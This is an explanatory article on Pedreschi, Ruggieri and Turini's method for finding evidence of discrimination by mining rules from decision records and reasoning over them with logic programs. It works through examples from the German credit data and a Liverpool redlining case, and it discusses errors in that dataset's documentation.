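# Combining rule mining and logic to find evidence of discrimination: the work of Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini

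## What the two papers propose and how their program works

Discrimination discovery is a branch of data mining, the automatic search for patterns in large sets of records. An analyst examines past decisions by a bank, an employer or a university for situations in which legally protected people, such as women or members of an ethnic minority, fared worse than others. Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, computer scientists at the University of Pisa, did much of the early work in the field. In 2009 and 2010 they published two papers under one title, *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination*. Both describe how to extract if-then rules from past decisions and reason about them with a program that encodes legal concepts. The aim is to find evidence strong enough to open a legal case, which requires less than proving why somebody was turned down.

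### The legal problem

Complainants, the people who allege discrimination, usually start with little evidence. Luong (2011) lists the obstacles they face in *Generalized discrimination discovery on semi-structured data supported by ontology*, a doctoral thesis that Turini and Ruggieri supervised. Unfair treatment is often hidden or indirect, and organisations seldom show how they make decisions. Documents and witness statements may not convince a court, and complainants may be unable to see the relevant records.

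Under article 8 of the EU's Race Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, a complainant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the respondent, the party she accuses, who must show that no breach took place. Lawyers call the evidence that shifts the burden prima facie evidence, from the Latin for "at first look". It is enough to prove a claim unless the other side rebuts it.

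Statistics can supply such evidence. *Discrimination Data Analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013), a survey of the literature, reports general agreement that statistical findings can establish a prima facie case, which the respondent may then answer with further arguments. A complainant does not strictly need statistics. It is enough to show that she was treated less favourably than one other person because of her sex or race. But *The Discovery of Discrimination* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2013), a later overview of their method, points out that a single comparison may be difficult to prove. The complainant may then try to show that her group is regularly treated unfavourably.

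She does not have to do this alone, because EU countries have equality bodies, public institutions that advise people, monitor compliance with anti-discrimination law and report on it. Their lawyers also work on the law itself. *Dynamic Interpretation III* (2012), published by Equinet, the European network of these bodies, describes a 2008 exercise in which members of a working group applied their own national laws to the facts of three real employment cases, including disputes over disability and sexual orientation. Two EU directives of May 2024 set minimum standards for the bodies' independence, resources and powers, and member states had until 19 June 2026 to write them into national law.

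Unlike the complainant, an authority that does obtain a lender's records has thousands of decisions to examine, and perhaps no particular suspicion about any of them.

### Two papers with one title

Classical statistical tests help an investigator check a suspicion of discrimination, but they are less useful for finding discrimination that nobody has suspected yet. For example, a lender might treat women and men alike overall but rarely lend to foreign women who want to buy a new car. An investigator would have to think of that combination before testing it.

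Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini presented the 2009 paper at a conference on artificial intelligence and law. It addresses discrimination by automatic decision support systems, which screen applicants for loans, mortgages, insurance or jobs. They accept that such software can make decisions less arbitrary, but it can still treat people unequally. Their method runs a pool of cases through the system and mines rules from its decisions.

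The 2010 article, a 43-page journal paper, starts from historical decision records instead, so it applies equally to a loan officer's past refusals. It adds numerical measures based on existing legal norms, each calculated from a small table that counts refusals and grants for protected people and for others. It also adds significance tests, which estimate how easily chance alone could have produced a gap. The article models affirmative action, meaning policies that deliberately favour a disadvantaged group, as well as favouritism. It also models the arguments a respondent can use to defeat an allegation.

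The papers' shared title names the two halves of the method, induction and deduction. Induction here means extracting general if-then rules from records of past decisions, and deduction means drawing conclusions from those rules with a logic program. Earlier work had already combined the two. *The Deductive Database System LDL++* describes work from 1999 in which logical rules steered a data-mining process and refined its raw output into knowledge of interest to a business. Turini was also the first author, with Baglioni and colleagues, of a 2006 book chapter on the subject, *Examples of Integration of Induction and Deduction in Knowledge Discovery*. The papers of 2009 and 2010 added legal concepts to the deductive half.

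### From records to rules

Ten invented loan records are enough to show how the inductive half works.

| Record | Sex | Purpose | Housing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | female | new car | rent | refused |
| 2 | female | new car | own | refused |
| 3 | female | new car | own | granted |
| 4 | male | new car | rent | granted |
| 5 | male | new car | own | granted |
| 6 | male | new car | own | granted |
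| 7 | female | furniture | own | granted |
| 8 | female | furniture | rent | granted |
| 9 | male | furniture | rent | refused |
| 10 | male | furniture | rent | refused |

An item is an attribute together with a value, such as purpose = new car. An itemset is a set of items. A classification rule connects an itemset to a decision:

sex = female, purpose = new car → refused

Two numbers describe the rule. Its support is the share of all records that satisfy both sides. Records 1 and 2 do, so the support is 2/10, or 0.2. Its confidence is the share of the records satisfying the "if" part that also satisfy the "then" part. Three women asked for a car loan and the bank refused two of them, which gives 2/3, or about 0.67. In general, writing supp(X) for the share of records that contain the itemset X,

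conf(X → C) = supp(X, C) / supp(X).

A rule of this kind summarises what happened. The bank need not have written it down anywhere, or even be aware of it.

This bank refused two of the five women and two of the five men. A gap appears only among the applicants for car loans, where it refused two of the three women and none of the men. A reader can find this by eye when there are only three attributes. With twenty attributes of four values each, there are 5²⁰ possible "if" parts, about 95 trillion, because each attribute can take any of its four values or be left out of the rule.

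To cope with these numbers, the analyst sets a minimum support, and the mining program discards every rule that falls below it. This saves a great deal of work. Adding an item to an itemset can never raise its support, so once an itemset is too rare, the program can skip all the longer itemsets that contain it.

The threshold matters legally too. Support counts people who fit the description and also received the bad decision, so, as Pedreschi and colleagues note, a minimum support amounts to a minimum number of people who may have suffered discrimination. Take the rule

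sex = female, purpose = new car, housing = rent → refused.

The rule has a confidence of 100%, but it covers only record 1. A minimum support of 0.2 removes it. In a file of 1,000 records, a minimum of 1% would require every rule to cover at least ten refused applicants.

If a rule must cover a minimum number of people, a woman whose circumstances few others share may have no rule to point to, although the law would let her build a case on one comparison. A low threshold would include rules that cover her, but also many others based on only a handful of people, and there is no mathematical way to decide where to set it.

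### Protected group and context

So far the program treats sex and housing like any other attributes. The law protects certain groups, so someone has to specify which items describe them. In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a companion article from 2010, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini leave this to the analyst, who compiles a list. An entry can be a single item, such as sex = female, or a combination, such as older people in a weak economic position, even if having little money is not itself a protected trait.

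A rule whose "if" part mentions a protected group is a potentially discriminatory rule, or PD rule. One that mentions no protected group is a potentially non-discriminatory rule, or PND rule. The authors write a PD rule as

A, B → C

where A is the protected group, B the context and C the decision. In the car-loan rule, A is sex = female, B is purpose = new car and C is the refusal. The context sets the terms of the comparison: the program compares women who wanted a new car with everyone who wanted a new car, and leaves the furniture buyers out of it.

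People can belong to more than one protected group. If the list contains both women and people over 52, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini also count women over 52 as a protected group. US courts have heard such cases as "gender-plus" allegations. The convention also ensures that there is only one way to split a rule, because everything on the protected list goes into A and everything else goes into B.

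Both PD and PND rules can describe either fair or unfair decisions. In the table, the PND rule housing = rent → refused has a confidence of 0.6 and mentions no protected group, yet it would especially disadvantage a minority whose members mostly rent. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini look for such cases by combining PND rules with outside knowledge, such as census data.

### What LP2DD does with the rules

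Both papers present LP2DD, a program that mines frequent rules, stores them as facts, represents legal concepts as logical clauses and then answers queries about them.

Logic programming differs from the more familiar kind, in which a programmer writes instructions for the computer to carry out in order. Here she writes facts, and clauses of the form "this is true if those things are true". A user then poses a query, and the system searches for values that make it true. The lines below are an illustration in the style of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language; they are not LP2DD's own code. The facts come from the invented table:

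```
rule([sex=female], [purpose=new_car],   refused, 0.667).
rule([],           [purpose=new_car],   refused, 0.333).
rule([sex=female], [purpose=furniture], granted, 1.0).
rule([],           [purpose=furniture], granted, 0.5).
```

Each fact holds one mined rule: the protected group, the context, the decision and the confidence. Empty brackets mean that the rule mentions no protected group. A full set would contain every rule above the minimum support; these four are the ones the example needs. Two clauses then express a simple notion of disadvantage:

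```
extended_lift(A, B, C, L) :-
    rule(A, B, C, P1), A \= [],
    rule([], B, C, P), L is P1 / P.

flagged(A, B, C, T) :-
    extended_lift(A, B, C, L), L >= T.
```

Capital letters stand for unknowns, `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". The upper clause looks up a rule about some protected group A (`A \= []` requires A to be non-empty), looks up the same rule without the group, and divides the first rule's confidence by the second's. The result is called the extended lift. The lower clause flags every rule whose extended lift reaches a threshold T, which the analyst may take from legislation or past judgments.

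A user can now ask in which contexts a protected group met refusals at one and a half times the average rate or more:

```
?- flagged(A, B, refused, 1.5).
```

Without the user specifying car loans, the system returns sex = female for A and purpose = new car for B, because 0.667 divided by 0.333 is 2. A complainant's lawyer could instead fill in the client's group and circumstances and check whether the records support the client's claim.

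The user can search for affirmative action with the same clauses by replacing "refused" with "granted". Pedreschi and colleagues do this by looking for rules in which a protected group receives a benefit unusually often. Here the query returns furniture loans, which the bank gave to both women who asked but to only half of all applicants. With ten records, this difference could easily be chance.

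Further clauses can represent the respondent's side, for instance by checking whether a legitimate job requirement accounts for a PD rule.

Mining alone produces a long list of rules, most of which are of no interest to a court. The clauses in the deductive half select the ones that matter under a stated legal definition, which is written in a few lines that a user can read and dispute. Someone who prefers a different measure of disadvantage can rewrite the relevant clause and run the query again without repeating the mining. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini designed the framework to accept whichever measure the user chooses, since they regard none of the available ones as superior to the rest.

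The deduction cannot make up for poorly chosen inputs, though. In the table, the bank refused both men who wanted to buy furniture, but no query about protected groups will report this if the analyst's list of those groups names only women. Similarly, if the minimum support is too high, the mining step discards rules that no clause can then find.

### DCUBE: the same analyses in a database

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini first wrote their analyses as stand-alone programs, for speed. In 2010 they rebuilt them around Oracle, a widely used commercial database, and called the result DCUBE, short for Discrimination Discovery in Databases. DCUBE stores the extracted rules in the database and carries out the legal reasoning with functions, procedures and ready-made queries in SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases.

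They chose SQL to reach a wider audience, since database administrators already know it and already deal with storage, fast queries and the exchange of data with other formats. The translation to SQL loses little of the reasoning above. To calculate an extended lift, for example, a query matches each PD rule in the table with the PND rule for the same context and divides their confidences. Databases routinely match rows this way.

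The authors' intended users were organisations that hold sensitive decision records, government anti-discrimination analysts, technical consultants in legal cases, and researchers in law, economics and the social sciences. These include potential respondents to a complaint, such as a bank, which can run the same queries on its own records before anyone complains, either to correct its practice or to prepare a defence.

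All of these people need to explore, since an answer about car loans tends to lead to another question. *DCUBE* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) therefore describes a planned conference demonstration in which audience members could query the extracted rules themselves after an introduction to the database and some sample queries. One question the paper gives as typical is under which conditions black applicants suffered an extended lift above 1.8 in a firm's recruitment data. Users can also define measures that DCUBE does not supply.

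## Direct discrimination: women refused car loans in a German bank's records

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini take many of their worked examples from the German credit data, which anyone can download from a repository at the University of California, Irvine. The file holds one record for each of 1,000 account holders at a German bank. Twenty attributes describe the person's finances, job, household and loan, and a further column classes 700 of the people as good and 300 as bad. They interpret "good" as credit granted and "bad" as credit refused.

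Because the file has columns for sex, age and foreign-worker status, it seems well suited to a search for direct discrimination, which means treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected trait. In *The Discovery of Discrimination*, their overview chapter of 2013, the authors mark three groups as protected: women, people over 52 and foreign workers. They then mine the rules that link these groups to a refusal and sort them by extended lift. Near the top they found this one:

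sex = female, foreign worker = yes, purpose = new car → refused

By their count, 47 female foreign workers asked for a loan to buy a new car and the bank refused 13 of them, so the rule has a confidence of 27.7%. For everyone who wanted a new car, the refusal rate was 17.5%. The extended lift is therefore:

elift(A, B → C) = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C) = 0.277 / 0.175 = 1.58

These women were 1.58 times as likely to be refused as the average applicant in the same context. A value of 1 would mean they were equally likely to be refused.

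Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini call a PD rule α-discriminatory if its extended lift is at least a threshold, α, and α-protective if the lift is lower. The rule above counts as prima facie evidence if α is 1.5 but not if it is 2. The authors acknowledge that legal systems have no agreed way of quantifying discrimination.

The average in the extended lift's denominator includes the protected group itself, which limits how high the lift can go and so matters when choosing α. If women make up half the applicants, their extended lift can never exceed 2, even if the bank refuses every woman and no men. In the German file, more than 95% of people are labelled "foreign worker", so the extended lift for foreign workers as a whole cannot go much above 1.05. That label can therefore hardly explain the rule's extended lift.

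### Completing the table

Other measures avoid this problem by comparing the protected group with everyone else in the context. They need a complete two-by-two table:

| | Refused | Granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | a | b | n₁ |
| Everyone else | c | d | n₂ |

The refusal rates are p₁ = a/n₁ for the protected group and p₂ = c/n₂ for the others. The chapter gives the top row, 13 refused and 34 granted, but the bottom row requires the total number of new-car applicants, and the public file doesn't match the chapter on these applicants. In the file's original version, 89 of the 234 records labelled "new car" are bad, which is 38% rather than the chapter's 17.5%. The protected group's refusal rate of 27.7% would be unusually low compared with an average of 38%, and there would be no discrimination case to bring.

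The 17.5% appears to belong to a different context. The file contains 183 people with no known savings, of whom 32 are bad, which is exactly 17.5%. In their companion article of 2010, Ruggieri and colleagues report a rule about women with no known savings that also covers 13 bad records and has an extended lift of 1.52. Leave out the very few women who were not labelled foreign workers, and 1.58 is a plausible result. So the chapter's example is probably a rule about savings under the wrong heading. On that assumption the table looks like this:

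| | Refused | Granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female foreign workers | 13 | 34 | 47 |
| Everyone else | 19 | 117 | 136 |
| All with no known savings | 32 | 151 | 183 |

The refusal rates are now 27.7% and 14.0%. The table shows four common ways to compare them, and the last column lists where each is used, according to the authors.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
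| Risk difference | p₁ − p₂ | 13.7 percentage points | UK law |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₂ | 1.98 | EU Court of Justice |
| Selection ratio | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂) | 0.84 | US law and courts |
| Odds ratio | (a/b) / (c/d) | 2.35 | legal research |

Both sides in a dispute can draw accurate figures from the same table. A complainant can use the risk ratio to argue that the bank refused women like her about twice as often as other people. The respondent can answer that these women's success rate was 84% of everyone else's.

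### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, the 84% figure would help the respondent under the four-fifths rule. A selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that an apparently neutral procedure disadvantages a protected group. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini express this rule as a threshold of 0.8 for the selection ratio.

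The 2013 chapter wrongly attributes the four-fifths rule to the Equal Pay Act. That 1963 Act covers unequal pay for men and women who do equal work. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. The guidelines cover employment decisions such as hiring and promotion, so a complainant could apply the rule to a bank's loans only by analogy. Even in employment, it is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers.

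### When measures disagree

All four measures agree on whether the protected group did worse than the others. They disagree about which gaps are worst. Take two invented contexts:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, protected group | 10% | 60% |
| Refusal rate, everyone else | 4% | 40% |
| Risk difference | 6 points | 20 points |
| Risk ratio | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Selection ratio | 0.94 | 0.67 |
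| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.25 |

Context 1 is the more serious case by the risk ratio and the odds ratio, but context 2 is more serious by the risk difference and the selection ratio, and context 1 easily passes the four-fifths test. The rankings differ because refusals are rare in context 1, and the ratio of two small refusal rates can be large even when nearly everyone in both groups gets a loan.

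In the German data, 84.6% of women who wanted a used car and had no checking account had a good record, compared with 96.3% of all such applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.88, which suggests a small difference, but the corresponding bad rates are 15.4% and 3.7%, a ratio of 4.15. To catch such cases, Ruggieri and colleagues define a stricter test, in which a rule is strongly α-discriminatory if the extended lift reaches α for either of the two outcomes. However, the test also flags very small groups, and the ratio of 4.15 is based on only two women with bad records.

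The choice of measure has practical consequences, because an investigator can look into only a limited number of rules by hand. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, ranked the rules from the German file by each measure and compared the top 1,000. The lists for the risk ratio and the selection ratio had the least in common. Someone who ranked by selection ratio would miss a rule with a risk ratio of 7.8 and would spend time on another whose risk ratio was only 1.24. An investigator following the EU approach and one following the American approach would therefore examine quite different sets of people in the same bank's records. (The study's conclusion swaps the EU and US labels, but its main text has them as in the table above.)

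Comparing with "the average" instead of "everyone else" also changes the list a great deal. The authors conclude in their chapter that choosing a measure is never neutral, because it involves a moral judgment about how bad different kinds of disadvantage are. That seems right, and it is a reason to choose the measure before looking at the rankings, since a party who chooses afterwards can pick the one that helps their case.

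### Could it be chance?

Thirteen refusals is a small number. For 13 out of 47, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying refusal rates that are reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about 17% to 42% and just includes the average of 17.5%. Comparing the two rows of the completed table gives a slightly stronger result, because the interval for the risk ratio, about 1.06 to 3.7, narrowly excludes 1, the value for equal treatment. The evidence would be borderline even if an investigator had suspected this group from the start.

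*Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) assesses the statistical significance of each measure with standard methods for comparing proportions, and extends the α threshold to take significance into account. An analyst can then search for gaps that are both large and hard to attribute to chance.

They also warn against ranking rules by statistical significance alone. Mild discrimination against thousands of people can rank above much harsher treatment of a small community, simply because the larger group has more records.

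Testing rules one at a time leaves a bigger problem, the number of rules. With a minimum support of 1%, Ruggieri and colleagues extracted 1.45 million PD rules from these 1,000 records. At 0.3% they extracted 20 million. If the bank treated everybody alike and an analyst tested each of the 1.45 million rules at the usual 5% level, chance alone could produce up to about 72,500 "significant" rules. Even if the analyst ranks these rules by the size of their gap, some of the largest gaps will be flukes.

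Lowering the minimum support makes this worse. The companion article reports a rule with an extended lift of 9 for people over 52 with large savings who had been in their jobs for one to four years. It would be hard to build a case on this rule because it is based on two people with bad records. Of the 18 people of all ages with that job history and those savings, only those two had bad records, and both were over 52.

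The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which for 1.45 million rules means accepting only results with a probability below about 1 in 29 million. The probability of the 13 refusals is far above that. This correction is too strict here because many of the rules describe nearly the same people, but some correction is still needed. A better approach would be to treat the mined rules as suspicions and test a few of them on records not used in the mining, such as the following year's loans, but the German file doesn't include a following year.

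### What the records really contain

This example would have been unreliable even with more data, because the file's documentation was wrong. Ulrike Grömping's *South German Credit Data* (2019), a report from the Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, used German-language sources to correct the descriptions of several columns. A revised version of the file is available in the UCI Machine Learning Repository as *South German Credit* (2019).

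The most damaging problem for a discrimination case is that the file contains no refusals. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a survey of more than 200 datasets, explain that the records come from a regional bank in southern Germany and cover the years 1973 to 1975. Everyone in them had received a loan, and "bad" means that the borrower did not make every payment on time. The figure of 13 out of 47 therefore measures how often borrowers had trouble repaying, not how often the bank refused applicants.

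A bank that demanded more of women than of men would tend to lend only to the safest women, who would then repay better than the men. A high rate of repayment trouble among female borrowers is therefore, if anything, evidence against unfair refusals.

It is also impossible to tell from the file which borrowers were women. The file combines sex and marital status in a single column, and the original documentation described one code as women who were divorced, separated or married. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, single men have that code too. Nothing else in the file distinguishes them from the women. The original documentation also reversed the foreign-worker codes, which implied that fewer than 5% of the bank's borrowers were German.

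The 47 "female foreign workers" were therefore women and single men, none of them foreign workers, and all of them had received the loan they asked for. This means the case is not evidence against the bank.

The sampling also distorts most of the measures, because whoever assembled the file deliberately included a much higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, so that both classes would be well represented. If the number of bad records in the completed table doubled, from 13 and 19 to 26 and 38, the risk ratio would drop from 1.98 to 1.77, although nothing about the bank had changed. The odds ratio would stay at 2.35 because the doubling cancels out, which makes it the safest of the four measures for a sample chosen by outcome.

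Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini published their chapter six years before the correction and relied on the documentation available then. Their formulas do not depend on what the columns mean, so the example still demonstrates the arithmetic. Fabris and colleagues note that the reversed foreign-worker codes do not harm purely numerical results but can mislead anyone who explores the data and interprets the findings, as discrimination discovery requires. They consider the error about sex more damaging. Many fairness studies have extracted sex from the combined column, and Fabris and colleagues consider such experiments noisy at best.

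Other researchers have less excuse for this error. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) still splits the combined column into sex and marital status. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 109 defaults among 310 women and 191 among 690 men, or rates of 35% and 28%. The difference is not reliable evidence about women, because an unknown number of the 310 were single men.

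### Looking for favourable treatment

The same search can look for loans granted to a protected group instead of refusals. Near the top of that list, the 2013 chapter has the following rule:

age = over 52, job = unemployed → granted

Its extended lift is 1.39, so older unemployed people were 1.39 times as likely to get a loan as unemployed people on average. This effect is larger than it sounds, because when a bank grants 70% of applications, even a group that is never refused has an extended lift of only 1.43. An α that suits refusals may therefore be far too high for grants.

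The authors suggest that such a rule could reflect affirmative action, for instance a scheme to help older unemployed people start a business. Authorities have reason to monitor these schemes as well as encourage them. The UN convention against racial discrimination, for example, does not allow special measures to leave separate rights in place after the measures have achieved their aim.

Extended lift cannot distinguish favouritism towards well-placed customers from a policy of helping disadvantaged ones. The difference depends on who the group is and whether the lender had a lawful scheme to help them. To look for favouritism, Ruggieri and colleagues replaced their list of disadvantaged groups with single men and people aged about 42 to 52. Rules linking these groups to loan refusals were rarer and weaker than those for the disadvantaged groups, while rules linking them to loan approvals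 were slightly more common and slightly stronger. The researchers read this as a sign that the bank favoured such customers.

Neither reading is correct for this file, because the single men are actually in the category that the old documentation called female, and a "granted" loan is one that the borrower repaid on time. The 1.39 means that older unemployed borrowers kept up their payments better than unemployed borrowers in general.

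## Indirect discrimination: applicants rejected by postcode

An employer or a bank can put a protected group at a disadvantage without knowing who belongs to it. Under the EU directives, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage compared with others. It need not be deliberate, and the practice is lawful if the employer can justify it.

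A well-known form of indirect discrimination is redlining, in which a lender turns down people from certain neighbourhoods. Where someone lives can stand in for race because many cities are segregated. *The Discovery of Discrimination* cites a simulation by Thomas Schelling in which segregation emerged even though people moved house only when fewer than 30% of their neighbours were of their own race. A city can therefore become segregated even if most of its residents are fairly tolerant.

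Decision records seldom include race, and in many countries organisations are not allowed to collect it. Even so, if a shop's decisions depend on postcode, and postcode is related to race, then the decisions are related to race too. But an investigator can mine only PND rules from a file without race, so she has no PD rule whose extended lift she could calculate. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini deduce the missing rule using a fact from outside the file.

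### The Liverpool shop

Their example is modelled on a real case, Hussein v Saints Complete House Furniture, but the numbers are invented. A furniture shop in Liverpool rejects 99% of job applicants from one postal area, where unemployment is high. The average refusal rate across the city is 9%. Mining the records gives two rules, neither of which mentions race:

postcode = 1234, city = Liverpool → refused (confidence 99%)

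city = Liverpool → refused (confidence 9%)

The census adds that 80% of the area's residents are black:

postcode = 1234, city = Liverpool → race = black (confidence 80%)

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini call such outside facts background knowledge. Besides the census, they can come from market surveys, experts or common sense.

Suppose that 1,000 people from the area apply, and that the applicants have the same racial mix as the residents.

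1. 800 of the applicants are black and 200 are not.
2. The shop refuses 990 people and accepts 10.
3. The records do not show who the 10 are. The best possible case for black applicants is that all 10 are black.
4. Even then, the shop refuses 790 of the 800 black applicants, or 98.75%.

In general, if the shop refuses a share γ of the area's applicants and a share β of them are black, the accepted share is 1 − γ. At best, all of these people are black, and they make up (1 − γ)/β of the black applicants. So

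refusal rate for black applicants ≥ 1 − (1 − γ)/β.

Dividing 98.75% by the city's 9% gives an extended lift of at least 10.97. (The chapter once calls the 9% an "admission rate", but the calculation treats it as a refusal rate.)

This is deduction: anyone who accepts the two mined rules and the census figure must accept the conclusion, although nobody recorded a single applicant's race. A logic program such as LP2DD can apply the same reasoning to every postcode in a file. In the illustrative style used earlier, the step needs one clause:

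```
min_refusal(D, A, L) :-
    rule([], D, refused, G),
    background(D, A, S),
    L is max(0, 1 - (1 - G) / S).
```

D is the neutral condition, A is the protected group, G is the share refused and S is the group's share of the area. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini compare this kind of inference to a familiar privacy problem, in which someone identifies the people in an anonymised dataset by combining it with outside information.

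### How much the bound can prove

The Liverpool figures are extreme, and the bound weakens quickly with milder ones. In the table, the city's average stays at 9% while the other two numbers vary.

| Area's applicants refused (γ) | Area's applicants who are black (β) | Minimum refusal rate, black applicants | Minimum extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 98.75% | 10.97 |
| 99% | 2% | 50% | 5.56 |
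| 70% | 80% | 62.5% | 6.94 |
| 70% | 40% | 25% | 2.78 |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 0 |

In the last row, 300 of every 1,000 applicants are black and the shop accepts 300, so it could have accepted every black applicant. Whenever β is at most 1 − γ, the bound is zero or negative and doesn't show that any black applicants were rejected.

The extended lift also depends on the city's average. Ruggieri and colleagues give a parallel example from New York, in which 95% of people in one neighbourhood receive a bad credit rating and 80% of them are black. The bound is about 94%, nearly as high as in Liverpool, but 25% of all New Yorkers in the example have a bad rating, so the extended lift is only about 3.7.

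Another weakness is that the census counts residents, including children and pensioners, while the formula needs the racial mix of the applicants. This hardly matters for the Liverpool shop, because the bound would still be 97.5% if only 40% of the applicants were black. But if the shop had refused 70% of the area's applicants, using 40% would cut the bound from 62.5% to 25%. An investigator should therefore try a range of plausible values for β before relying on the result.

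### Compared with whom?

The figure of 10.97 compares black people from one postcode with everyone in Liverpool. The same formula applies to the 20% of applicants from the area who are not black. The shop refuses at least 95% of them, so their extended lift is at least 10.56. Compared only with other people from the area, black applicants must have an extended lift between 0.997 and 1.01, which is no meaningful difference. The 10.97 therefore mostly measures the disadvantage of living in that postcode.

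The postcode rule disadvantages black people as a group only if they are more likely than others to live in that postcode, and the 80% figure alone does not show that they are. Suppose two cities each have 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 come from the postcode and 400 of those are black. In each city, the shop refuses 99% of the 500 regardless of race. It treats all other applicants alike, and its overall refusal rate is 9%.

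| | City 1 | City 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of all applicants | 10% | 80% |
| Refusal rate, all black applicants | 42% | 9% |
| Refusal rate, all other applicants | 5% | 9% |
| Minimum extended lift from the bound | 10.97 | 10.97 |

City 1 has a serious case of indirect discrimination and city 2 has none, yet the bound is identical.

The cities also differ in the share of their black applicants who come from the postcode. Ruggieri and colleagues allow for background facts in this direction too, from race to postcode. In city 1 the share is 40%, so the shop refuses at least 40% × 98.75% = 39.5% of all black applicants, over four times the average. In city 2 the share is 5%, which guarantees only that the shop refuses at least 4.9%, well below the average. A complainant who relies on the 10.97 alone should expect the respondent to ask for this share.

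### Groups and proxies that nobody listed

The deduction also requires someone to decide in advance which groups to look for. Berendt and Preibusch (2014), in *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining*, argue that a fixed list of protected attributes is insufficient because discrimination changes. Their example is mothers, who increasingly seem to face discrimination at work even as open discrimination against women has declined. Being a parent hardly predicts a person's sex, so a search for stand-ins for sex may miss the problem. Someone has to notice it and define "mother" as a new category, which takes judgment as well as statistics. Lack of job experience might carry the same statistical risk as motherhood, but few people would think it unjust to reject someone for it.

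The objection is weaker when a file records both sex and parenthood. Women are already on the list, so the mining program can treat parenthood as a context and compare mothers with all parents. The objection is much stronger when the file has no sex column, or when the people affected share no listed trait.

Berendt and Preibusch want tools that highlight suspicious patterns for people to explore, alongside tools that hide them from decision-makers. They compared the two approaches in an experiment with 215 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some participants played bank clerks deciding whether to grant loans. Others played staff at an anti-discrimination agency judging whether the bank was likely to grant them.

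Each participant saw one of three versions of the rules from a fictitious data-mining tool. The ordinary version showed all the rules. The highlighting version marked the forbidden rules in red, meaning any that used gender, age, nationality or marital status, and the hiding version left them out. In the first two versions, a participant who counted the forbidden rules would reach the wrong answer.

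Both special versions led to significantly more correct decisions than the ordinary one, in both roles. Agency staff with the hiding version, for example, got 77% of decisions right (184 of 240). Participants also had to give reasons, and bank clerks gave more accurate and less discriminatory ones with the hiding version. Agency staff were better at identifying the factors in the rules with the highlighting version, but its lead over the hiding version was not significant at the study's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). Even with the attributes hidden, between 3% and 14% of the clerks gave at least one of them as a reason.

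This modestly supports giving equality bodies tools that display discriminatory rules, as DCUBE does. The clerks with the hiding version had an easier task, since they had no forbidden rules to spot and ignore. The experiment also did not test the objection to fixed lists, because every participant used the same list of four attributes.

In *Proxy Attribute Discovery in Machine Learning Datasets via Inductive Logic Programming* (2025), Gonçalves, Gouveia and colleagues address the related problem of finding the proxies themselves. They start from a file that records the protected attribute and search for rules that predict it from the other columns. Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that looks for logical clauses that fit given facts and examples. The rules it learns are already a logic program, whereas Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini mine rules first and reason about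 them afterwards.

The researchers used their tool, PADTAI, on a fire department's promotion records and found that 94% of candidates with a combined exam score above 79 were white. An earlier analysis had missed this because it divided the scores at 70.

By default, PADTAI accepts a rule if its precision (the same as confidence) is above 85%, its coverage (the same as support) is above 10% and its recall is above 15%. Recall is the share of people with the protected trait whom the rule picks out. Across ten datasets, the default settings produced 15 proxy relations, and the loosest settings produced 83, involving 49 attributes in eight of the datasets. In the other two, a set of criminal risk scores called COMPAS and a bank's marketing records, the tool found the relations the researchers expected, but they were too weak to pass any of the thresholds.

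Ten of the 15 default relations come from the German credit file, where nearly everyone has the same foreign-worker code. A rule that picked people at random would predict that code with a precision above 95%, so many of the ten are probably meaningless. Dividing a rule's precision by the overall rate, as extended lift does, would show which ones.

With its default thresholds, PADTAI would also miss the kind of proxy in the Liverpool example. In city 1, the postcode has a precision of 80% and a coverage of 4%, so it fails both thresholds. PADTAI cannot find proxies for race in a file that doesn't record race, but an investigator could run it on another file that does and use the resulting rules as background knowledge.

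### Disparate impact in US lending

American lawyers call indirect discrimination "disparate impact", and federal regulators have largely stopped acting against it in lending. In April 2025 an executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, issued a final rule citing the order. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act, the main federal law against credit discrimination, does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

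This reversed a position that regulators had held since 1977. They had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB argues that the Act itself contains no such language. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971 and in housing in 2015, but it has never ruled on them under this Act.

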